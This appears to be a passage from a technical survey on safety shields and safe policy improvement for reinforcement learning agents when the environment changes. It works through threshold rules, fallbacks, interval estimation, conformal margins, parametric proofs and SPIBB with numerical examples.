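| Risks of the four actions | Absolute rule, $\lambda=0.05$ | Relative rule, $\delta=0.5$ |
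|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 | All four | Only the first |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | First three | First two |
| 0.07, 0.075, 0.20, 0.40 | None | First two |
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | None | All four |

With a relative threshold, the shield is strictest when one action is perfectly safe and most permissive when every action is very risky. In the last row, it would let the agent take an action with a 90 per cent risk. Jansen and colleagues chose the relative rule because in some states every action is risky, and the agent still needs a way to identify the least risky one. An absolute rule can leave the agent with no permitted action. After the environment changes, though, an operator can learn from an empty list of permitted actions that the required level of safety is no longer achievable. Under a relative rule, the operator would miss this unless someone also monitored the risk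 of each action.

Both rules assume the agent makes the best possible choices afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can make the actual risk much higher. A shield could assume the worst later choices instead, but it would block many more actions.

### When no action meets the threshold

Brorholt and colleagues combine an absolute threshold with a relative fallback. Their shield uses two settings, $\theta$ for the acceptable risk and $\kappa$ for the width of the fallback:

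$$\text{allowed}(s)=\begin{cases}\{a: q_h(s,a)\ge 1-\theta\} & \text{if at least one action qualifies}\\[4pt]\{a: q_h(s,a)\ge \max_{a'}q_h(s,a')-\kappa\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

By default, $\theta$ is 0.05 and $\kappa$ is 0.01, so an action normally needs a safety probability of at least 0.95. If four actions have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, the shield allows the first three.

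Suppose a shift reduces these probabilities to 0.93, 0.925, 0.80 and 0.60. None reaches 0.95, so the fallback applies and allows every action within 0.01 of the best. Only the first two actions meet the resulting cut-off of 0.92. The agent can continue, but these actions carry risks of 7 and 7.5 per cent, which exceed the 5 per cent limit.

This only works if the shield has the new probabilities. If it still has the old ones, it keeps allowing the first three actions and never switches to the fallback. The third action now has a 20 per cent risk, and the agent may well choose it if that action used to earn the most reward.

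Near the threshold, the rule can also give the agent more freedom when danger increases slightly. If the two best actions have probabilities of 0.951 and 0.94, the shield allows only the first. If the first drops to 0.949, the fallback takes over and allows both. Setting $\kappa$ to zero avoids this by leaving only the safest action, or several if they tie. Jansen and colleagues also mention the single safest action as a possible fallback.

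Galesloot and colleagues, who proposed this fallback, prove their safety guarantee only for cases in which every state has an action that meets the threshold. They offer the $\kappa$ rule, which the proof does not cover, as a practical measure for other cases. One of their tests used randomly generated tasks in which many actions had an appreciable chance of eventually leading to a trap. With little data, the shielded agents' average scores were slightly negative, so some of their policies could still enter traps, but they did better than the unshielded agents. The tasks were this dangerous from the start and did not change.

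In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the shield learned its probabilities during training. At first it used the fallback for most decisions because it had no data showing that any action was safe. In most tasks it needed the fallback much less after one or two updates. The exception was a task in which an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft flying at randomly changing altitudes. There the shield kept relying mostly on the fallback, and 8.3 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although $\theta$ was 5 per cent. Because the environment was static, the fallback made up for a lack of data rather than a loss of safe actions.

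Another way to deal with an empty list is to switch to a default policy. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the shielded policy as

$$\pi^{S}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')} & \text{if } S(s,a')=1 \text{ for some } a'\\[8pt]\pi_{\text{default}}(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

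where $S(s,a)$ is 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it does not. A car's default might be to brake, and a drone's might be to hover. The formula has a gap where the shield allows an action to which the policy gives no probability at all, because the denominator is then zero. Heck and colleagues handle that case by choosing uniformly among the safe actions.

The agent uses the default action only when the shield has rejected every action, including the default, and nothing in the formula ensures that the default is the least risky of them. If the default is the fourth action in the example above, the agent takes a 40 per cent risk when a 7 per cent one is available. The $\kappa$ rule does better as long as the shield's probabilities are roughly right. If a change in the environment has made them meaningless, a default that works in a wide range of conditions may be better.

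A shield can also block every action by mistake. Shperberg and colleagues assume that what counts as catastrophic is the same in all tasks. They keep a table of every state and action that has proved catastrophic, which a group of agents shares so that none repeats another's mistake. On the walkway from the previous section, the table would block the one fatal action at each step. If a shift made that action the only safe one, three agents would fall while trying the others. The table would then block all four actions, and later agents would depend on the default policy even though a safe action existed.

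### Small risks over a whole episode

A threshold applied only to the present state does not limit the risk over a whole episode. Heck and colleagues give the example of a task that ends in an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Before the end, the agent has two chances to make a move that fails 10 per cent of the time. Making that move once raises the total risk to 19 per cent, and making it twice raises it to 27.1 per cent.

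Suppose the limit for the episode is 20 per cent, and a shield uses it as an absolute threshold. The shield allows the first risky move because the agent could still avoid the second. If the agent survives, the shield allows the second as well, because the risk from that point on is again 19 per cent. An agent that takes both exceeds the limit, although the shield allowed each move. The $\theta$ and $\kappa$ rule has the same weakness, since it does not count the risks the agent has already taken.

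A shield with a memory can keep a risk budget. In this example the budget is 10 percentage points, which is the 20 per cent limit minus the unavoidable 10 per cent. The first risky move uses 9 points. The second would use only 8.1, because the agent reaches it 90 per cent of the time, but that is more than the 1 point left, so the shield blocks it.

But a budget cannot solve the problem completely, because a shield observes only what happens in one episode. Heck and colleagues show this with another small task, in which the probability of failure may be at most 50 per cent. The agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When an agent in the first room chooses the fatal action, the shield cannot determine what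 it would have done in the second. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms lets through the policy that always fails, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that met the limit.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some tasks have no shield that both enforces the limit and leaves every acceptable policy unchanged. In the example, a safe compromise is to decide in advance that the shield will allow the fatal action only in the first room.

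Their analysis assumes that at least one policy meets the limit. If a shift raises the unavoidable risk in the first example from 10 to 25 per cent, the budget is negative before the agent acts, and no shield can keep the total risk under 20 per cent.

### What an agent learns from a blocked action

Blocking an action also keeps the agent from learning through experience to avoid it. Suppose a Q-learning agent, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward, starts all its estimates at 0 and loses one point per step. After some training, the allowed actions in a state are estimated at about $-5$, while the blocked action is still at 0. If someone removes the shield, the agent immediately takes the blocked action.

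When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can have the agent record a punishment for the action it proposed, so that it learns to avoid that action without ever carrying it out. The designer can instead have the agent credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned, but the agent may then learn to prefer the unsafe action, because the shield always turns it into a safe one.

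Punishing an agent when the shield rejects its action can make the agent perform worse. Alshiekh and colleagues tested several shields on a grid with a moving opponent, and the agent found the best route in only one version, where it ranked three actions at a time and was not punished for the ones the shield rejected.

A fixed punishment also gives the agent little information about why the action was bad, since the signal is the same for a 6 per cent risk as for a 60 per cent one. The shield could instead give the agent the calculated risk of each action, or the part of the specification that the action might violate. The agent could then learn risk and reward separately. After a shift, the designer could correct the risk estimates without changing the reward estimates, which is not possible when punishments are already mixed into them.

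Blocking actions can also deprive a shield of data if it learns from the agent's experience, as the one by Brorholt and colleagues does. Such a shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it has too little data on. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield whenever it explores, which happens on 5 per cent of steps. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five tasks. But over 100 steps, the agent has a more than 99 per cent chance of making at least one choice without the shield.

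Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay in place after training, whether or not the agent receives punishments. With punishments, the agent usually learns to avoid unsafe actions, but its final policy may still include some.

A shield can be removed if its restrictions are built into the policy. Galesloot and colleagues apply their shield while computing a policy from recorded data, so the policy gives every blocked action a probability of zero and needs no separate shield as long as the model is correct. After the environment changes, however, the designer has to compute a new policy, whereas a separate shield can be replaced without recomputing the policy.

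### Guarantees that depend on a correct model

A shield without probabilities, like the one for the water tank, depends only on which outcomes the model lists as possible. Its guarantee still holds after a shift that makes a listed outcome more frequent. If the model includes the possibility that a robot slips, the shield is still correct when the robot slips twice as often. The guarantee fails when an outcome occurs that the model doesn't list. For example, if a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

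The shield by Alshiekh and colleagues stops blocking actions once the agent's observations contradict the model. The game they use to build the shield counts any such contradiction as a win for the controller, because they designed the shield to work only where the model is correct. Every action then leads to a winning state, so the shield allows them all. A designer who expects the environment to change would have to treat the contradiction as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

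A probabilistic shield is more fragile, because its guarantee can fail even if only the frequencies of the possible outcomes change. In the *Pac-Man* experiments, a program could compute a new shield for a new maze from the map and the existing ghost model. But if the ghosts began to move differently, the new shield would be wrong too.

A shield can allow for errors in its model by planning for a set of models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values and proves that every policy the shield admits is safe for that set. The guarantee still holds if the environment changes within the set, but the shield has to be more cautious. In the braking example, a shield that covers friction values from 0.4 to 0.8 must leave 51 metres for stopping, even on dry tarmac where half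 that distance would do. It still brakes too late on ice with a friction of 0.2, which is outside the range it covers.

Galesloot and colleagues calculate their sets from data. If an action has been tried $N$ times, the interval around each estimated probability extends by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

in both directions, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the true value lies outside. The guarantee holds with high probability for the environment that produced the data. Suppose a robot has slipped in 5 per cent of its trials and $\delta_T$ is 0.001. After 100 trials the interval reaches up to about 24 per cent, and after 10,000 trials only to about 7 per cent. If the floor then gets wet and the robot slips 20 per cent of the time, the shield based on 100 trials still covers the true value, while the one based on 10,000 does not.

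## Updating a shield after the environment changes

After a floor gets wet, a robot needs a shield computed from the new slip rate, which it can measure only by moving on the wet floor. With an adaptive shield, the agent acts under its current shield and counts where each action leads. Periodically, a program converts the counts into estimated probabilities, recalculates how safe each action is, and replaces the shield. The agent then collects more data under the new shield, and the cycle repeats. In an earlier version of this idea, cited by Brorholt and colleagues, Pranger and others built a simplified model of the environment from past observations and used it to maintain a shield.

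### Interval estimates

Suppose an agent tries an action $N$ times and slips $k$ times. Its estimate of the slip probability $p$ is $\hat p=k/N$. If every attempt has the same slip probability and the attempts are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by $\eta$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\eta\right)\le 2e^{-2N\eta^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to the permitted failure probability $\delta_T$ and taking logarithms gives $2N\eta^2=\ln(2/\delta_T)$. Solving for $\eta$ gives the half-width formula in the previous section. With $\delta_T=0.001$, the logarithm is about 7.6, so the half-width after 50 visits is $\sqrt{7.6/100}$, or about 0.28. Making the interval ten times narrower, with a half-width of about 0.028, takes a hundred times as many visits, or 5,000.

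A shield needs all its intervals to be right at once, so Brorholt and colleagues divide a total failure probability equally among all the uncertain transitions. This widens the intervals only slightly. With a total of 0.1 and 1,000 uncertain transitions, $\delta_T$ falls to 0.0001 and the half-width after 50 visits rises from 0.28 to 0.31.

By default they use another estimator, called linearly updating intervals, from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It starts from a wide interval $[L,U]$ and gives it the weight of a few imaginary observations, up to ten in their experiments. As long as the data agree with the interval, the new bounds are

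$$\frac{10L+k}{10+N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{10U+k}{10+N}$$

If the linear method's first interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1, 50 slips in 1,000 visits narrow it to between 5.0 and 5.9 per cent. Hoeffding's interval for the same data, at $\delta_T=0.001$, has an upper bound of 11.2 per cent. The linear method makes a shield usable much sooner, but its interval has no stated probability of containing the true value.

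### Pessimistic and optimistic shields

Once the program has an interval for each transition, it has to decide which values in the intervals to use. A pessimistic shield, also called a robust one, uses the worst:

$$\underline{q}_h(s,a)=\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline{W}_{h-1}(s')$$

The minimum is over all transition probabilities that fit the intervals, and $\underline{W}_{h-1}$ is the probability of staying safe afterwards, calculated in the same way. An optimistic shield uses the maximum instead. In an example by Brorholt and colleagues, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the highest allowed probability is 20 per cent, so the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

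Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared pessimistic shields with shields that use the point estimate $\hat p$ as if it were exact. With small and moderate amounts of data, the point-estimate shields often failed to reach the required safety level, although many yielded high rewards. The pessimistic shields stayed well above that level but yielded lower rewards when there were few samples. As the data grew, their results approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities.

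A pessimistic shield can take a very long time to allow a harmless action. Suppose a slip counts as an accident and the limit is 5 per cent. With Hoeffding's interval at $\delta_T=0.001$, the robot has to complete 1,521 attempts without a slip before the shield allows the move. Much of this delay comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that every attempt succeeded. If the true risk were 5 per cent, 135 successes in a row would already have a probability below 0.001. But even 135 attempts are hard to collect while the shield still blocks the action.

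An optimistic shield lets the agent start exploring by allowing any action that the data have not yet shown to be dangerous. This is reasonable if the agent can survive its mistakes. On the walkway in the earlier section, where three of the four actions became fatal, an optimistic shield without data would allow all four.

### Old data after a change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes one slip probability for all $N$ attempts, and a shift breaks this assumption. In an invented example, a robot has moved forward from a certain cell 1,000 times and slipped 20 times. Then the floor gets wet, and the robot slips in 10 of its next 20 attempts. Pooling all the attempts gives 30 slips in 1,020, or about 3 per cent, although the slip rate is now 50 per cent.

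The interval doesn't show the error, because its upper end is only 9 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, a pessimistic shield blocks the move only after the robot has made about 43 attempts on the wet floor and slipped about 21 times. A shield based on the point estimate blocks it only after about 200 attempts and 100 slips.

The new data contain clear evidence of a change. At a slip rate of 2 per cent, the chance of ten or more slips in 20 attempts is less than two in a trillion. Pooling loses this evidence because it ignores the order of the observations.

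Three remedies are common. Forgetting gives older observations less weight. At each new attempt, the program multiplies the existing counts by a factor slightly below 1 and then adds the new result. A sliding window keeps only the latest attempts, all at full weight. A reset deletes all observations from before the change. The table shows the results of applying each method to the example after 20 attempts on the wet floor, assuming the slips within each period are evenly spread. The interval for forgetting uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted averages.

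| Method | Estimated slip rate | Interval at $\delta_T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all data | 3% | 0 to 9% |
| Forgetting, factor 0.98 | 18% | 0 to 38% |
| Window of 50 attempts | 21% | 0 to 49% |
| Reset at the moment of change | 50% | 6 to 94% |

Only the reset produces an interval that contains the true rate. The other methods still mix old and new observations, so the 0.001 failure probability doesn't apply to them yet.

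Forgetting and windows also limit how precise the shield's estimates can become, even if the environment stops changing. A window of 50 attempts never gives a half-width below 0.28, so a pessimistic shield with a 5 per cent limit would block even a perfectly safe move forever. With a window of 1,521 attempts the shield could allow the move, but the last dry-floor observations would drop out only after 1,521 attempts on the wet floor. A forgetting factor closer to 1 likewise reduces the half-width but makes old observations fade more slowly.

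The window's effect also depends on whether it is measured in attempts at each action or in hours. If it is measured in attempts, the program keeps all its old data about any corridor that the robot has not entered since the flood, so the shield there still relies on dry-floor data. If it is measured in hours, the program also loses correct data about places that the robot rarely visits, and a pessimistic shield will then block them.

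A reset has no such permanent drawback, but a person or a program has to detect the change first. Resetting after a false alarm throws away good data. If only one corridor is wet, resetting the whole map also deletes the robot's data about the dry rooms.

A program can also cap the weight of past evidence so that new observations always have enough influence on its estimates. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* limits the strength of its estimators' priors in an experiment where the distribution changes. The experiment leaves out the Hoeffding-type intervals because their guarantees "lose all meaning" after such a change.

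### Learning a shield from nothing

The algorithm by Brorholt and colleagues, designed for environments that stay the same, uses none of these remedies and only adds to its counts. Their experiments are still useful here because the shield starts with no data, as it would after a full reset.

The designer must know the transition graph, which lists the states each action can lead to, but need not know the probabilities. The agent learns by Q-learning, and the program updates the estimates and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The experiments covered 21 configurations in five simulated tasks, with each run repeated 100 times. The last column of the table gives results for the default shield, which was pessimistic, used linearly updating intervals and had an acceptable risk of 5 per cent.

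| Task | States | Source of danger | Unsafe episodes of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane changes altitude at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | The agent slips towards a predator, more often when close to it | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | The agent slips in random directions near holes | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | One of two long roads carries a risk at every step | 0.0% |
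| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well can drag the agent in near the checkpoints | 3.9% |

This shield was compared with two baselines, an agent without a shield and an "oracle" agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In most tasks, the agent with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as the oracle. The unshielded agent generally committed more, even though it received a penalty for each one. Under its final policy, 99.2 per cent of the unshielded agent's episodes in the gravity task were unsafe, compared with 4.5 per cent for the oracle. In the crossroads task, 40.1 per cent of the unshielded agent's episodes were unsafe.

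The safety measures reduced reward. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent scored 30.35, the oracle 19.86 and the default adaptive shield 8.27. The adaptive shield scored lower than the oracle partly because it was not given the probabilities.

The default shield used its fallback rule for most decisions until the first update or two, and for longer in the aircraft task. With Hoeffding-type intervals, the shield needed more data, so it sometimes kept using the fallback in other tasks too. The optimistic shields mostly used the normal threshold from the start because they treated almost every action as safe.

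A robot that resets its data after a shift may therefore spend up to 1,000 episodes with a shield that ranks actions by little more than guesswork. Accidents during that period were tolerable in these simulations.

The first shield update also temporarily lowered the reward in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity tasks, because the new shield allowed different actions and the policy had to adapt. After a real shift, the policy would have to adapt to the changed environment and the changed shield at the same time.

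More frequent updates made the final policy less safe in three of the tasks. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent in the aircraft task and from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent in the antlion task. The gravity task showed the opposite effect, with no unsafe episodes at 250 and 8.2 per cent at 2,000. A designer can choose the slower schedule where it works better if the environment is static, but after a shift it leaves the agent acting under an outdated shield for longer.

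The aircraft results show another weakness of pessimistic shields. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. This narrowed the intervals along that route, so the shield rated it safer than unexplored routes with wide intervals and forced the agent to stay on it. Optimistic shields let the agent explore more. After a shift, a pessimistic shield would rate the route with the most old data as the safest, even if the change had made it dangerous.

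The unshielded exploration steps from the previous section are meant to reduce this problem. When Brorholt and colleagues limited exploration to permitted actions, the agent generally stopped trying new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route. Exploring outside the shield would also let an agent discover that a change in the environment had made a blocked action safe, but a randomly chosen action could be fatal.

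### Outcomes missing from the graph

Like the model behind the water-tank shield, the known graph cannot represent an outcome it doesn't list, and here new data do not help. If the graph lists only one-cell slides and the robot now slides two cells, every model that fits the intervals gives a two-cell slide a probability of zero. Even the pessimistic shield then does not account for it, no matter how often the robot slides that far.

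Actions with a single listed outcome are the worst case. The method treats that outcome as certain and assigns it no interval, so no amount of data can change its probability. On the walkway, a step that had always led to the next plank would still be rated perfectly safe after the plank was gone.

A designer can add possible outcomes, including falls and long slides, to the graph in advance. The pessimistic shield then has to treat each one as possible until the data rule it out, so it blocks even more actions at first.

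### Inferring hidden properties

Keeping separate counts for each state works for small grids. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously rarely visits the same state twice, so it needs to apply what it learns in one state to others. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers changes in friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity. Each affects many states at once, so a short stretch of movement can improve predictions well beyond the places the robot has visited.

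Their system predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ functions:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions $g_i$ are pretrained neural networks that stay fixed. As the robot moves, the program finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the observed transitions. The policy also receives these weights as input, so both the policy and the shield can adjust without retraining.

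When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. If the task is to stay at least a distance $d$ from obstacles, the score of an action is

$$\text{score}(a)=\left(\text{predicted distance to the nearest obstacle}-d\right)-2\Gamma_t$$

The margin $\Gamma_t$ allows for prediction errors. It appears twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. An action passes if its score is above zero, and the shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass.

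The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses the sizes of past errors to bound the next one. With $t$ past errors ranked from smallest to largest, the margin is the one at position $\lceil(t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ at 2 per cent, so with 100 past errors the margin is the 99th smallest. The next error has at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the margin if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

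### When no sampled action passes

If every sampled action fails the test, the shield executes the one with the highest score, even if that score is negative. This fallback minimises risk only among the sampled actions, which come from the policy, so it can miss a safe action that the agent could have taken. Suppose that after a shift the policy gives safe actions a total probability of only 5 per cent. A sample of 10 actions then includes a safe one about 40 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50 about 92 per cent. Kwon and colleagues varied the sample size from 5 to 50 and found no consistent effect, which they attribute mainly to large prediction errors.

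Their theorem shows how the guarantee weakens as safe actions disappear. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. The share of steps with a violation is then at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

If at least one action passes at every step, the limit is $\delta$, or 2 per cent. If none passes on 30 per cent of steps, the limit rises to 31.4 per cent. If none ever passes, the limit is 100 per cent and the theorem provides no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the shield finds a passing action whenever one exists, which would require a very large sample.

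To save time, the shield runs its full test only when the robot is close enough to a hazard that a single step could cause a violation. In the experiments, the full test ran on between 7 and 29 per cent of steps. The shield decides when to run it using a fixed figure for how far the robot can move in one step. If a change in the environment lets the robot move farther than that, the shield may skip the full test when it is needed.

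### Conformal margins after an abrupt change

Errors from before and after an abrupt change are not exchangeable, so the ordinary conformal guarantee no longer holds after the change. Suppose 500 past errors are all about 1 centimetre, and a sudden loss of grip raises later errors to 10 centimetres. With $\delta$ at 2 per cent, the ordinary method keeps the margin at 1 centimetre for the first ten steps after the change, because there are still too few large errors to raise it.

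Kwon and colleagues point out that exchangeability generally fails in sequential decisions anyway, and they use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin to recent errors. This version can react sooner, but only after it has observed an error under the new conditions. It is designed to keep the share of errors that exceed the margin near 2 per cent over time. That permits about 20 such errors in an episode of 1,000 steps, and all of them could come right after the change, when the robot is in the most danger.

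The theorem assumes that the margin holds with the stated probability, so it doesn't cover this period. The experiments don't cover it either, because the hidden properties change only between episodes. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield runs without the conformal margin while it collects the errors needed to calibrate that margin. A robot that starts work in changed conditions would therefore lack the margin when it knows least about those conditions.

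### Results on unseen dynamics

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. In training, the hidden properties took values between 0.3 and 1.7. In the test, they took values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and the researchers added obstacles. The extra obstacles probably left fewer safe actions, though the paper doesn't report how many remained.

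The system combined the shield with a change to training that penalises actions with a high expected long-term cost. The researchers compared it with six safe reinforcement learning algorithms that were given the true hidden properties, which the combined system had to infer. Under the new conditions, the combined system came close to the best mix of high reward and few violations in every task. CPO and Saute kept violations low but earned much less reward, and results for the other four algorithms varied widely.

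The shield or the training penalty alone also did well, but less consistently. A separate test of the penalty suggests that it contributes little to safety by itself. In the goal task with the simpler robot, the base algorithm violated the constraint on 2.50 per cent of steps. With the penalty added at four strengths, the rate was between 2.37 and 2.89 per cent.

The comparison is limited because each result rests on three training runs, and the prediction functions needed data from 1,000 earlier episodes of 1,000 steps each, collected by a trained policy. Kwon and colleagues warn that if such data cover extreme conditions poorly, the shield may fail while its users still trust it. They recommend using it as one of several layers of protection.

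### Proofs that hold for a range of values

A shield can avoid some of this statistical uncertainty if an expert knows the form of the physical laws and only a few parameters are unknown. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove in advance that a controller is safe for every parameter value within given bounds. The controller then narrows the bounds as it takes measurements.

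One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, with both $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. Let $B$ be the strongest braking the driver can command, $\underline\theta$ a lower bound on $\theta$, and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$. The train can then always brake at a rate of at least $\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$, so from speed $v$ it stops within

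$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi)}$$

Before each decision, the shield checks whether the train could still stop in time if it carried out the proposed acceleration until the next decision and then braked fully. If not, the shield overrides the agent with a fallback such as full braking. The designers also have to prove that at least one action is available in every state that satisfies the model's safety condition. The shield therefore always has an action to permit, as long as the bounds are correct.

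Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and the initial bounds guarantee braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring the delay between decisions, the shield keeps 400 metres free for stopping. After some measurements, the bounds guarantee 0.85, and 235 metres are enough. Then wet leaves cover the rails, and the train can brake at only 0.6, so it needs 333 metres. If it starts braking 235 metres from the stopping point, it passes that point at about 11 metres per second.

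The proof is still valid, but it shows that the train is safe *if* the bounds hold, and they no longer do. The method by Feng and colleagues changes a bound only when the new value is tighter, because it treats $\theta$ and $\varphi$ as fixed, and more data about a fixed number should never make a safe state unsafe. New measurements of weak braking therefore cannot loosen the bounds. A designer who expects shifts would have to restore the initial bounds after each one, which works in this example because 0.6 is above 0.5. If braking fell to 0.4, even the initial bounds would be wrong.

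In another version of the train example, the slope of the track varies with position, and the expert knows how quickly it can change from one metre to the next. A measurement of the slope gives a tight bound at that spot, but the bound widens as the train moves away. In principle, a designer could also widen a bound over time by assuming a maximum rate at which the brakes can deteriorate. This would handle gradual wear but not a sudden patch of leaves.

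Measurements also use up a limited safety budget. With $n$ equally weighted measurements, each with a noise level of $\sigma$, the allowance for noise in a bound is

$$\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ grows as the permitted chance of error $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the allowance is about 0.48 for a single measurement and 0.048 for a hundred. The program subtracts each $\varepsilon$ from a fixed total and skips further updates when the total can no longer cover them. It may not use the same measurement in two decisions, and it may not look at the results before deciding how to weight them, since it could otherwise pick out the favourable ones. A train that had to relearn its brakes after every change in the weather would spend this budget faster than one on a track that stays dry, and once the budget was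 gone it would have to drive with whatever bounds it had left.

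## Safe baselines and how far a learner may depart from them

A shield needs a model of what makes an action dangerous. A designer without one may still have a safe baseline, which is an existing policy, such as a hand-built controller, that is known to perform acceptably. The learner can then copy the baseline where it has little data and depart from it where the data support a change.

### Safe policy improvement

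Safe policy improvement starts from a fixed set of data that the baseline $\pi_b$ has collected. From these data alone, an algorithm must produce a new policy $\pi$ that is probably no worse than the baseline:

$$\Pr\left(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\rho$ is a policy's expected return in the true environment, $\zeta$ is the loss the designer tolerates, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error.

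The obvious method is to estimate the transition probabilities from the data and compute the best policy for the estimated model. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tried this 100,000 times on a five-by-five grid, with new data each time. The method beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice, and one lucky result could make such an action look excellent.

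### The SPIBB rule

The algorithm that Laroche and colleagues propose, called SPIBB after the paper's title, doesn't let the learner draw conclusions from so few trials. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$ in the data, and let $N_\wedge$ be a threshold that the designer chooses. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\quad\text{if } N(s,a)<N_\wedge$$

In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

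In an invented example, a robot at a junction can take the main corridor, a side corridor or a ramp, and the threshold is 20 visits. Based on the data, the side corridor seems to be the best choice and the ramp the worst.

| Action | Baseline probability | Visits | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Side corridor | 0.2 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Ramp | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 |

The ramp keeps its 0.1 because three visits are too few to judge it. The other 0.9 goes to the side corridor.

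Suppose a flood makes both corridors dangerous and leaves only the ramp safe. The learner takes the ramp one time in ten, as often as the baseline would. The algorithm may not raise the ramp's probability until the robot has taken it 17 more times. That takes 170 arrivals at the junction on average, and on 153 of them the robot drives into a flooded corridor.

### What the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that the SPIBB policy satisfies the condition above with

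$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\left[\hat\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi_b)\right]$$

where $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the return, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat\rho$ is a policy's performance in the estimated model. The part with the square root allows for errors in the estimates, and the bracket is the improvement that the data predict.

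The allowance is very large. The grid in the experiment has 25 states and four actions, with $\gamma=0.95$ and a highest possible return of 1. At $\delta=0.05$, a threshold of 20 visits gives an allowance of about 128, which guarantees nothing, since every policy's return lies between 0 and 1. An allowance of 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) checked the bounds of several such algorithms in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* and also found them useful only with huge amounts of data. A designer can also choose $\zeta$ and $\delta$ first, then find the required threshold by binary search, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains.

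The practical case for SPIBB therefore depends on experiments. On the grid, with a threshold of 20, the average performance of the worst 1 per cent of runs did not fall below the baseline, and with large datasets the policies were close to optimal.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the algorithm knows the baseline's probabilities, and that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, SPIBB was not completely safe at thresholds of 10 or less with 20 or fewer recorded trajectories. The proof also assumes that the new policy will run in the environment that produced the data, an assumption that no longer holds once the environment changes.

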